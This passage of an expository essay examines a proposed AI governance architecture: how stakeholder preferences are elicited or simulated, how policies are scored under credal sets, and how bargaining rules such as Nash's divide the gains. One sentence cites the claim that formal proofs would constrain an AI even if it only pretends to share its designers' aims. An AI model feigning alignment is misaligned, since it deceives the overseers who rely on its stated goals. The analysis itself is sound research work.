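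*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for AI systems assembled from models that different groups contribute, and argues that contributors have a legitimate claim on how the whole system is used. The researchers assembled and ran their own test systems centrally, so the vote remains a proposal.

### Whether people repeat their own answers

A model fitted to people's answers can only be as reliable as those answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise.

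In the larger of two studies, 52 participants gave enough answers to analyse. They chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contested pairs. Tossing a coin would give about 59% over 20 presentations of a pair, so the answers were far from random. But only five of the 52 never changed their answer on any repeated pair.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients:

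| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 73.4% |
| The same person in two sessions | 79.6% |
| A fixed rule applied to two sessions' questions | 88.6% |

The rule in the last row never changes, so the disagreement there comes from fitting models to so few answers. Disagreement was nine points higher for real people, which suggests that participants changed how they made decisions. By this measure, a person disagreed with their own model from another day about three-quarters as often as with a stranger's.

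These were small American samples with nothing at stake, and kidney allocation is only one kind of moral choice. The inconsistency may also matter less than it seems. People wavered most when their fitted priorities for the two patients were close. If somebody wavers because they value two policies almost equally, a solver that picks the wrong one leaves them only slightly worse off by their own standards. But the patients would still care which of them got the kidney, and other people affected by a policy in the OAA would care which policy was picked.

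For serious decisions, Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same questions again at different times. Elicitors are software, so they could do this easily. They could also save people time by choosing each question based on earlier answers, a method called active learning. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) finds that how well this works depends on the assumptions designers make about a person's preferences and on how much the person's answers vary. Neither method would address the problem of people misstating their wishes to get a better bargain.

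### Simulated people

Language models can now predict a person's answers to kinds of questions the person has never been asked. Bioethicists have proposed using similar predictions for patients who can no longer speak for themselves.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how well a language model could imitate each of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants then answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model what each person had said, but not their answers to the test questions, and had it imitate that person.

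The original version became known for a score of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this does not mean that the simulations got 85% of answers right. It is their accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers after two weeks. The researchers have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and now give the raw figures for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

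| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

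Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a score of 92%, which overstates how much the simulation captures about the person, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same calculation. Measuring from that common answer is more informative. People's own consistency is 20.2 points above it, and the best simulation without special training is 13.5 points above it, about two-thirds of the way. The demographic simulation is barely one point above it, so an elicitor given only a stakeholder's age, race, politics and so on would mostly report what Americans in general say.

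The interviews and surveys did not make the simulations more accurate in the economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with somebody else or whether to cooperate for a joint gain. The average error was 0.29 for the simulations with the most information and 0.27 for the demographic ones, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games themselves. The simulations' choices were also closer than real people's to those that maximise one's own earnings.

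This is a problem for the OAA because bargaining is more like these games than like an opinion survey. A solver that relied on simulated stakeholders would probably underestimate how much people are willing to give up for one another.

Park and colleagues also measured distortions across whole samples. Simulated people vary less than real people, and their attitudes match their ideology more closely. Adding interviews and surveys closed about half of the typical gap between simulations based on demographics and real participants. Even so, a policy could leave every simulated person above their disagreement point while some real people with unusual views fell below theirs.

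Predicting groups is easier than predicting individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual training records. On new questions from surveys of a familiar type, one would have to move about 4.5% of its predicted answers to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% if the national figure were used as the prediction.

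A model can predict a group's preferences perfectly and still be wrong about many of its members. Suppose 60 people out of 100 favour a policy, and a model predicts exactly that split but assigns the answers to individuals at random. On average, it will be right about only 52 of them. This may not matter if the parties to the bargain are countries, but if they are people, each has their own disagreement point, and the solver has to identify which people the policy would leave below theirs.

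Researchers already simulate opinions about government policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses the OECD's survey of adult skills to create simulated adults who evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. Their evaluations might help a government find weaknesses in a policy before it consults anyone. But Canadians have not endorsed or rejected the strategy just because a model imitates people like them.

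### What people would say on reflection

Asking a person can reveal errors in a simulation of their preferences. Ammann's standard, what affected publics would endorse on reflection, is harder to check. If Leila rejects the week-long power cut today, that doesn't refute a prediction that she would accept it after careful thought.

The method used to obtain a stakeholder's preferences affects how she can dispute the operators' account of them. If the operators misreport what she said, she can point to the record. If they infer her preferences from a fitted model that gets them wrong, she can say so, and her answer is evidence against the model. But if they claim to know what she would want on reflection, they can treat her disagreement as a sign that she hasn't reflected enough.

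In 2022, Dalrymple said that his proposal did not aim for "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. Ammann's standard is much less ambitious, since it concerns particular specifications, such as acceptable levels of risk. She also wants diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about these specifications, so people would do some of the reflecting themselves.

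Real deliberation produces evidence that a prediction cannot, because participants can read the reports, hear objections and then say what they think. But the result may depend on who else takes part and how long they talk, so two well-run assemblies could reach different conclusions. People who did not attend have not endorsed anything, so for most of the public "would endorse" is still a prediction, now based on what the participants said after deliberating.

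Thinking for longer may not settle a person's view either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system inferring preferences should give more weight to decisions people make after lengthier deliberation. In the kidney study, however, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. On one contested pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for their usual answer. A few seconds are hardly deliberation, but the result is a reason not to treat slowness as a sign of conviction.

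In its October 2024 call for proposals, ARIA asked which tools best support representative input and collective deliberation about specifications. It cited WeBuildAI as an example of existing work, and cited the papers by Boerstler and by Zhi-Xuan among those describing limitations to overcome. ARIA then funded teams including the Meaning Alignment Institute and a team of Ovadya, Thorburn, Konya and Redman, whose project is called "Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure". ARIA planned for projects to begin in March 2025 and last up to 18 months. It wanted results that other parts of the programme could use, from algorithms to decision procedures that an organisation could write into its bylaws.

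### Whether preferences can represent values

Even if the elicitors recorded everyone's preferences perfectly, they might still miss what people care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference is a "thin" concept because it shows that somebody ranks one option above another, but not why. Suppose two villagers oppose a dam, one because it is expensive and the other because the site is sacred. If somebody proposed a cheaper dam, the first villager would change sides, but a system that had recorded only that both opposed the original dam could not predict this.

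On this view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. In the proposed model, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs these standards against one another as far as they can, and finally decides. This could help explain the wavering in the kidney study, since somebody who has to construct an answer each time may construct it differently.

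Sometimes people cannot weigh their options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, adding £100 a year to the offer abroad would make the person prefer to move, but many people would be as torn as before. A single utility function cannot represent this, because it must score one option higher or give both the same score. Experiments have found that people have such incomplete preferences.

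"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes many AI systems for different roles, each following standards that the relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed to. It concludes that developers should not try to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity.

The OAA already avoids part of this criticism. Its desiderata are conditions on how the future unfolds rather than scores for single moments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend temporal logic, a formal language for such conditions, over ordinary reward functions. Elicitors can also ask the villagers for their reasons, which someone only observing their behaviour could not do. Before any computation begins, stakeholders negotiate over what principles to consider, which is close to what the critics want.

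Defenders of utility functions can also argue that somebody has to choose a policy even when values conflict, so a visible trade-off is better than a hidden one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are usefully compact and can serve as approximations. But the defenders' argument justifies making a decision, without showing that the number in the solver represents what a person with conflicting values wants. The objection is therefore strongest where the solver turns a stakeholder's conditions into a single utility.

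One proposed remedy is to give each option a range of utilities. Suppose a stakeholder's disagreement point is 4 and, because their values conflict, they rate a policy anywhere from 3 to 7. The solver counts the policy as a gain for them if it uses the midpoint of 5, but must reject it if it uses the lower end, because they might be worse off than with no deal. The range better reflects what the person can honestly say, but if many stakeholders have conflicting values and the solver always uses the lower end, it may find no policy that meets everyone's minimum.

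## How each policy is scored inside the world model

A stakeholder with perfectly clear preferences can still be unsure how good a policy is, because nobody knows exactly what the policy would do. The solver has to turn this uncertainty into a number before it can compare policies.

### From possible futures to a score

To score a policy, the software runs it inside the world model. At each step the policy chooses an action and the model supplies the possible next states, until the run reaches a fixed end date. The run produces a trajectory, which is a record of its states and actions. In Kolly and Segerie's description, each desideratum has a value, so a simple way to measure the stakeholder's utility is to add up the values of the desiderata that the trajectory meets.

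Suppose a coastal town puts a value of 8 on going 20 years without a major flood and 2 on keeping its fishing fleet. Under one probability distribution, a policy gives a 75% chance of avoiding a major flood and a 50% chance of keeping the fleet. The town's expected utility is 8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 7. Under another distribution, with stronger storms, the chance of avoiding a major flood is only 50% and the fleet's chance is unchanged, so the expected utility falls to 5.

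The credal set contains both distributions and doesn't say how likely each one is to be right. The town's expected utility is therefore a range, and its score is the bottom of that range:

score = min over all *P* in the credal set of E*ₚ*[*u* | policy]

Here the score is 5. Kolly and Segerie use an example from finance to explain why one might want a worst-case score. Analysts have a standard formula for ordinary price movements, but nobody can put a reliable probability on the kind of crash it leaves out. A worst-case score can allow for the crash without that probability. davidad's post does not spell out the solver's arithmetic, but the simulator that trains the policies also exposes them to pessimistic versions of events, so a worst-case score is the natural reading.

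If the credal set is wide enough to include every disaster anyone can imagine, every policy scores close to zero, but if it is too narrow, the real world may lie outside it. A commenter under davidad's post said that much of the plan depends on this part, and that if the idea is sound, somebody should be able to show it working in a toy example. According to the commenter, davidad agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.

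Worst-case scores also have a drawback when there are several stakeholders, because each one's lowest score can come from a different distribution. Suppose policy A gives farmers 10 and the town 2 if the climate turns wet, and farmers 2 and the town 10 if it turns dry. Policy B gives both of them 3 in either case. The worst-case scores are (2, 2) for A and (3, 3) for B, so B looks better for both. But if the farmers and the town agreed on any probability of a wet climate between 1/8 and 7/8, both would expect more from A. At 50%, A is worth 6 to each of them. A's score of (2, 2) combines the farmers' result in a dry climate with the town's result in a wet one, and these can't both happen.

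### Measuring the gain over no deal

A bargain also depends on how each policy compares with no deal. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem, and the credal set contains two models, M1 and M2, along with mixtures of them:

| | Policy | No deal | Gain from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| If M1 is true | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| If M2 is true | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Lowest figure in the column | 3 | 1 | −2 |

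If the solver takes the lowest score for the policy and the lowest score for no deal separately and then subtracts, it finds a gain of 3 − 1 = 2. Both scores come from M2, so the subtraction leaves out M1, and if M1 is true, the party loses 2.

The alternative is to calculate the gain under each distribution and take the lowest, which is −2. This figure can never be higher than the one from subtracting worst cases, because under the distribution where the policy does worst, the no-deal outcome is worth at least its own minimum. The gain there is therefore at most the difference between the two minimums.

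The two methods also respond differently when somebody adds a scenario to the credal set. Suppose the modellers add M3, in which the policy is worth 3 and no deal is worth 0. The difference between the worst cases rises from 2 to 3, even though the party would still lose 2 under M1. A bleak enough forecast of life without a deal can therefore make almost any policy look like a gain for everyone. If the solver instead compares the policy with no deal under each distribution, a new scenario can lower the smallest gain but never raise it.

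The proposal does not specify which comparison the solver should make. Some of its safety conditions, such as the limit on added risk of death discussed earlier, compare outcomes with and without the system. davidad also says in a footnote that during an initial period, while the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure, only the effects of its own actions would count towards the safety features. But these rules determine which policies are safe enough to consider, not how to measure a stakeholder's gain from the bargain.

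Taking the lowest gain makes it hard for any policy to pass. With ten stakeholders and 50 models, all 500 comparisons must come out at zero or above, and a single model in which one company wins the race safely could block every policy. Subtracting worst cases lets more policies through, and a cautious party might reasonably accept a policy because it improves the worst that could happen, much as people buy insurance. But a policy that improves everyone's worst case may still leave somebody worse off under some models, so only the stricter comparison supports a claim that the bargain benefits everyone under all the models considered.

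### When stakeholders believe different models

So far the stakeholders have shared one credal set, but Dalrymple would also let them supply different world models. The solver could pool these models into one set and use it to score policies for everyone, or it could score policies for each stakeholder using that stakeholder's own model.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a resource worth 1. Alice thinks a certain event has a 90% chance of happening, and Bob thinks it has a 10% chance. An equal split gives each of them 0.5. They could instead agree that Alice gets everything if the event happens and Bob gets everything if it doesn't. By their own beliefs, each then expects 0.9, a gain of 0.4, although one of them is certain to end up with nothing. If the solver pools their beliefs into a credal set running from 10% to 90%, the worst-case expected value of this agreement is only 0.1 for each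 of them, so the equal split scores higher.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens when parties with different beliefs build a machine that acts for them over many steps. Each party has its own utility function and its own probabilities for what the machine will observe. Critch proved that after the machine has observed a history *h*, a Pareto-optimal policy must choose the action that maximises

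*w*₁ × *P*₁(*h*) × E₁[*u*₁ | *h*, action] + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*h*) × E₂[*u*₂ | *h*, action]

for some fixed starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. *P*₁(*h*) is the probability that the first party gave to those observations in advance, taking the machine's actions as given, and E₁ is that party's own expectation.

An action taken after a history *h* matters only if *h* happens, so when the parties negotiate, each weights its value by their own probability of *h*. Both therefore expect to do better if the machine favours each party in the histories that party considers more likely than the other party does.

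As a result, the machine gives more priority to whoever predicts its observations better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the event happens, the ratio of their weights becomes 9 to 1. If a second, independent event with the same forecasts also happens, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. A party that gave zero probability to an event that then happens permanently loses all its weight.

Critch illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between two people. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, so both dislike risk. One is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and the other is 90% sure that the tint will be green. Each therefore expects 27 if the whole cake goes to whoever is right about the colour, compared with 20 from splitting it. A machine that keeps the weights on the two people's utilities fixed can't carry out this bet, because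 the tint doesn't change how much either person values cake. Whatever the weights are, at least one person expects less than 27.

A small experiment shows how the shift in priority can look to the losing side. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes an agent on a simulated frozen lake with two goals, one for each party. The first party believed that the agent's moves always work, while the second believed that it slips 20% of the time. The agent first headed for the second party's goal. It turned towards the first party's goal after eight moves without a slip, which had a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of happening if the second party was right.

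The researchers then used the second party's own beliefs to estimate how much reward it expected at each point. Its expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In another run, the agent slipped on its first move, and the first party immediately knew that the agent would never reach its goal. Desai and colleagues note that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation.

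If the OAA scores policies for each stakeholder using that stakeholder's own model, its bargains could work the same way. Two governments might sign with equal weights, and ten years later the system might almost ignore one of them because its forecasts had turned out badly. The theorem assumes each party has a single probability distribution, so it does not apply unchanged to credal sets, but the parties still have an incentive to bet. If Alice's range is 80% to 95% and Bob's is 5% to 20%, their bet is still worth at least 0.8 to each.

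Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them, and he calls this critical. If Bob has seen data that Alice hasn't, she should want to see it before betting against him, and might give up some of her weight in exchange for it. Critch warns that parties could misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions will affect them.

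### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob agree on a policy only because they disagree about the world. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some people expect the bridge to bring in so many products, people and techniques that the country's old way of life will disappear, and they would welcome that. The others treasure their traditions and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening them.

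Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge. An outsider's reason to act must come from people's reasons for their preference, not from the preference itself, and here those reasons conflict. He assumes that people are reflective and can defend their views, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone being foolish.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a sharper example of the conflict, in which two gentlemen consider fighting a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so he expects at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting and prefers to fight. But if they fight, one wins and the other dies, so their utilities add up to −4. If they agreed on each man's chance of winning, their expected utilities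 would also add up to −4, and at least one of them would refuse.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, though they don't claim that society should stop it. They propose that society must respect unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. With this restriction, society's utility becomes a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities become a weighted average of individual probabilities. If Alice's and Bob's forecasts have equal weight, the average is 50%, and at that probability their bet is worth no more to either of them than an equal split.

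This condition excludes some useful deals, because people who cooperate often disagree about the odds. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) suggests a milder test. Everyone must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and there must be some single belief under which everyone would prefer it. In the paper's example, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but can't afford to risk her own money. An investor gives it 30% and would still put in $1 million for half the profit. This deal passes because both would accept it at either probability. Alice and Bob's bet fails because Alice gains from it only if the event's probability is above 50%, and Bob only if it is below.

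The OAA could apply this test fairly easily, because the test requires people's utilities but not their actual beliefs. But the test is weak because the shared belief can be one that nobody holds and that the evidence contradicts.

There is still a case for letting people bet. Alice and Bob both want the agreement and both know that one of them will lose, so anyone who forbids it overrides them both. Rivals who cannot settle their disagreements about the future might also find a bet easier to accept than a compromise, and Critch developed his theory partly to make shared AI systems more attractive than an arms race.

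These arguments are strongest when the people who make the bet also bear the loss and can survive it. A government that stakes its influence over a powerful AI on a forecast is betting on behalf of millions of people, many of whom may think the forecast is wrong.

Mongin separates the idea that society should follow unanimous preferences from the idea that political decisions get their legitimacy from the people. Voters might unanimously elect a president whom some of them consider the worst candidate, each for strategic reasons. The result is legitimate because they chose it, regardless of whom they preferred. Similarly, Alice and Bob's signatures could give their bet a legitimacy that it doesn't get from a solver calculating that both expect to gain.

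Scoring everyone by one shared model would remove the bets, but it might also override people's own beliefs. Suppose a policy is worth 10 to Bob if some event happens and nothing otherwise, while no deal is worth 4 to him either way. If the event has an 80% chance in the shared model, the policy scores 8 for Bob, which is 4 more than no deal. But Bob thinks the chance is 10%, so he values the policy at 1 and expects to lose 3.

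Theory doesn't settle what the shared model should contain either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a result by Danan and others. If a group respects unanimity whenever its members' tastes do not conflict over the outcomes at stake, every distribution in the group's set must be a weighted average of distributions its members hold. For Alice and Bob, that allows a single figure of 20% or 80%, or the whole range from 10% to 90%, and these choices favour different people.

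For policies with large or irreversible effects, the solver should probably require that each stakeholder gain under both their own model and the shared one. The first requirement would protect Bob from policies that benefit him only under a model he rejects, and the second would exclude agreements that depend entirely on somebody being wrong. Fewer policies would pass, and stakeholders who still wanted to bet could do so openly, as a separate decision.

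Even agreement about probabilities can mislead when people have different evidence. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and very few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and keep the result secret. An observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is even, the opposite of what they agree on.

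If the two people hear each other's answers, they can make the same inference and correct themselves. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the duel paper's restricted condition would still require society to respect such agreements, which economists call complementary ignorance. This is a good reason for the OAA to have stakeholders share their evidence while they build the world model, before the solver compares their forecasts.

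### What a proof establishes about real gains

If the model checker proves that a policy respects the desiderata, the proof covers the whole trained network, including parts that no human understands. davidad argues that such a proof would rule out violations of the formal specification whatever their cause, even if the AI only pretends to share its designers' aims.

However, the guarantee applies to the model. davidad says he used to criticise similar proposals because "the map is not the territory". He now finds it plausible that people can make good enough maps, although he thinks this is quite likely to require credal sets. Kolly and Segerie concede that credal sets do not deal with unknown unknowns, the facts nobody has thought of. If no distribution in the set includes a particular way a pandemic could start, the proof does not cover it.

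Proving that a policy is safe also does not prove that each stakeholder gains from it. davidad hypothesises that the world model can describe enough of the critical dynamics to end the acute risk period. Such a model might describe pandemics and computing power well but fish prices poorly, and fish prices could decide whether our coastal town is better off. Kolly and Segerie say it is unclear how much of human civilisation the simulation would have to include even for the plan's own purposes. The checker could in principle prove a minimum gain for every stakeholder, but somebody would first have to specify the no-deal outcome to compare against, and the stakeholders' utilities would have to reflect what they actually want.

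Ammann recognises that as machines do more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must check carefully. She also wants systems to monitor incoming observations while they run and raise an alarm when these don't fit the model. An alarm could show that the credal set no longer covers the real world.

Monitoring can't show what would have happened without the bargain. Suppose that, ten years after deployment, a company earns half of what it used to. The operators cite models in which a race would have ruined the company, and the company cites models in which it would have won. Both sets of models may fit the ten years of data equally well, because they differ only in what they predict for a world where nobody deployed the system.

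## How the choice of bargaining solution divides the gains

By this stage the solver has a figure for what each stakeholder can expect from each policy, but it still has to pick a policy. How the gains are divided depends on the bargaining rule, which davidad left open.

Suppose Priya and Sam have three policies to choose from. Policy A is worth 12 to Priya and 0 to Sam, written (12, 0). Policy B is worth (4, 5), and policy C is worth (0, 6). Without a deal they get (0, 0). They can also agree on a lottery, such as a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B. The numbers represent each person's preferences over gambles. For example, Sam values B at 5 and C at 6, so he would be equally happy with B for certain or with a 5/6 chance of C and a 1/6 chance of no deal.

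Under each of the four best-known rules, the outcome is A, B or a lottery between them. If A has probability *p* and B has probability 1 − *p*, Priya expects 4 + 8*p* and Sam expects 5 − 5*p*.

### Four rules

Nash's rule maximises the product of the gains, (4 + 8*p*) × (5 − 5*p*), which is largest at *p* = 1/4. Priya then expects 6 and Sam expects 3.75.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the rule from axioms, which are conditions that a rule must satisfy in every bargaining problem. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out four of them:

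- Pareto optimality, which davidad also asks for.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the parties swap places, they get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of somebody's utility doesn't change which policy or lottery wins.
- Contraction independence: if some of the losing options disappear, the winner stays the same.

Nash's rule satisfies all four, and no other rule does.

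Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of axioms. Their rule starts from the best outcome each party could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point, which is 12 for Priya and 6 for Sam. It then gives both of them the same fraction of their best possible gain. Writing *a* for a party's best outcome, the condition is

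(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*a*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*a*₂ − *d*₂)

Here (4 + 8*p*)/12 equals (5 − 5*p*)/6 at *p* = 1/3, so Priya expects 6.67 and Sam 3.33, each 56% of their own maximum. The rule keeps Nash's other axioms but replaces contraction independence with individual monotonicity. Under individual monotonicity, a party must not end up worse off when new options appear and everybody else's best outcome stays the same.

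The egalitarian rule, which Kalai characterised in 1977, gives everyone the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. Here the two gains, 4 + 8*p* and 5 − 5*p*, are equal at *p* = 1/13, so Priya and Sam each expect a gain of 4.62. The rule's axioms include strong monotonicity, under which new options never make anybody worse off. In place of scale invariance, they include the weaker condition that adding a constant to somebody's utilities makes no difference.

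The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of utilities. The utilities add up to 12 under A, 9 under B and 6 under C, so the rule picks A. It is Pareto-optimal, treats the parties alike and satisfies contraction independence, but the disagreement point doesn't affect its choice unless its designers add a floor. Harsanyi defended the rule by asking what people would choose if they were equally likely to be anybody. Someone with an even chance of being Priya or Sam expects 6 from A, 4.5 from B and 3 from C.

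| Rule | Chance of A | Priya expects | Sam expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 12 | 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 33% | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Nash | 25% | 6 | 3.75 |
| Egalitarian | 8% | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Priya would rank the rules in the order listed, and Sam would rank them in reverse. When two parties choose among Pareto-optimal outcomes, one can gain only if the other loses, so they will disagree about which rule to use if they can predict the outcome of each.

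### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Tripling all of Sam's numbers makes B worth (4, 15) and C worth (0, 18). His preferences stay the same, because he still values B at five-sixths of C.

| Rule | Chance of A before | Chance of A after |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 25% | 25% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 33% | 33% |
| Egalitarian | 8% | 48% |
| Utilitarian | 100% | 0% |

Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule choose the same lotteries as before. The utilitarian rule switches from A to B because B's total is now 19. The egalitarian rule instead makes A much more likely, because Sam now appears to gain so much from B that his chance of getting it must fall to keep his gain equal to Priya's. On his original scale, his expected utility falls from 4.62 to 2.61.

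So the egalitarian and utilitarian rules work only if somebody can say how a unit of Sam's utility compares with a unit of Priya's. As Kıbrıs points out, the egalitarian rule treats utilities as more than a description of each person's own preferences. (Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as failing scale invariance, but this is a mistake, since scale invariance is one of the axioms that define it.)

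One can try to avoid the comparison by rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. B then scores 1/3 + 5/6 = 1.17, A and C score 1 each, and the utilitarian rule picks B. But this assumes that the best outcome matters equally to everyone, even if it would save Sam's life and only shorten Priya's commute. The elicitors have no obvious way to measure the difference, because asking Sam and Priya about gambles shows how each of them compares B with C, but not how his gains compare with hers.

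### When the menu changes

In the OAA, the menu of policies comes from a search that could always have run longer or started elsewhere. The axioms therefore affect who would want the search to continue.

Removing C, which no rule had selected, leaves Nash's lottery unchanged. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, however, it lowers Sam's best outcome from 6 to 5 and raises the chance of A from 33% to 40%, so Priya now expects 7.2 and Sam 3. A stakeholder under this rule has a reason to propose an extreme policy, even one that will never win, because it raises the best outcome against which the solver measures their gain.

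Nash's rule has a different weakness, which is that finding a new policy can leave one person worse off. If C is available again and the search finds a policy D, worth 9 to Priya and 3.5 to Sam, Nash's rule picks D with certainty because its product of 31.5 is higher than that of any alternative. Sam drops from 3.75 to 3.5, even though the discovery only added to what he and Priya could achieve together. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both would gain, with Priya expecting 7.75 and Sam 3.88. Under the egalitarian rule both would rise to 4.77. If the solver used Nash's rule, Sam could reasonably want the search to stop before it found D.

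The alternatives to Nash's rule also need to be modified to meet davidad's specification. Suppose two cities each want a new laboratory, which is worth 10 to the city that gets it, and a university gains 10 from either site. A fair coin toss gives the three parties (5, 5, 10). Giving each party an equal fraction of its largest possible gain would require discarding half of the university's gain to reach (5, 5, 5), which isn't Pareto-optimal. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to machine learning to maximise the worst-off group's relative improvement, notes this problem when there are more than two parties. A known remedy is to maximise the smallest fraction, then the second smallest, and so on, which keeps (5, 5, 10). The egalitarian rule can have the same problem with only two parties and needs the same remedy.

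### What the lottery adds, and what it can cost

If Priya and Sam could not use lotteries, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian formulas would all select B, and only the utilitarian rule would differ. Nash's lottery gives Priya 2 more than B does and Sam 1.25 less, and no single available policy gives that result.

The expected figures are averages, so they don't show that one time in four the draw will select A and Sam will get nothing. Nash accepted such results, writing that a fair bargain might use "a probability method to decide who is to gain in the end".

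A defender of the lottery can reply that Sam's utilities already reflect how he feels about risk. If they are accurate, he likes the lottery as much as a sure outcome worth 3.75, so counting the risk against the lottery would count it twice. I would accept this argument for someone who has looked at the odds and agreed to them. Sam has a stronger complaint if a program worked out that he would accept the gamble and then entered him in it.

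Lotteries also weaken the promise that nobody will fall below the disagreement point. Suppose A would give Sam a utility of −1, slightly worse than no deal. Nash's rule then gives A a 1/6 chance. Sam's expected utility is 4, above his floor of 0, but he ends up below that floor if the lottery picks A. The solver could instead allow only lotteries in which every possible result meets everybody's floor, but this would leave fewer compromises.

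davidad suggests drand, a public service that regularly publishes random numbers, as the source for the draw. Stakeholders could check the draw itself, but not whether 25% was the right chance to give A. He also doesn't say whether the draw would come before or after the stakeholders review the bargain. If it came first and selected A, Sam would be voting on a policy that he knew gave him nothing. If it came afterwards, he would be voting on the odds.

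Randomness is easier to defend when the same decision comes up many times. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model might vary its answers to a controversial question, because any single answer will leave out considerations from one side. Over thousands of conversations, each side's considerations would be included in some of the answers. The OAA might deploy a top-level policy once and keep it for decades, so a stakeholder who lost the draw would have no later chance to make up the loss. If the policies could alternate, the operators might run A for a quarter of the time and B for the rest. This would give Sam close to 3.75 without a gamble, provided the benefits build up steadily, but alternating would not work for anything irreversible.

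### How caution affects a party's share

Somebody is risk averse if they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. In the earlier example, Nash's rule gives each of the two laboratories 50 of the 100 computer hours if neither has a fallback and both are indifferent to risk. If the second laboratory is instead risk averse, with utility equal to the square root of its hours, the first few hours matter a lot to it and it is very reluctant to lose them.

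Nash's rule now maximises *x* × √(100 − *x*), where *x* is the number of hours for the bolder laboratory. The maximum is at *x* = 66.7, so the cautious laboratory gets only 33.3 hours. It would get the same share if both were indifferent to risk and it had half the other's bargaining weight, because a square root is a power of 1/2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it slightly more, 38.2 hours.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. As Kıbrıs describes it, under both rules a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk averse. This is troubling if people are cautious because they are poor. A family with no savings will usually be more afraid of losing a deal than a rich company will, and under either rule that fear reduces the family's share.

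However, the theorem covers only the division of something certain, and the results of an OAA policy would be uncertain. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that the effect can reverse. If an agreement might leave a party worse off than no deal, a more cautious party may need better terms before it will accept.

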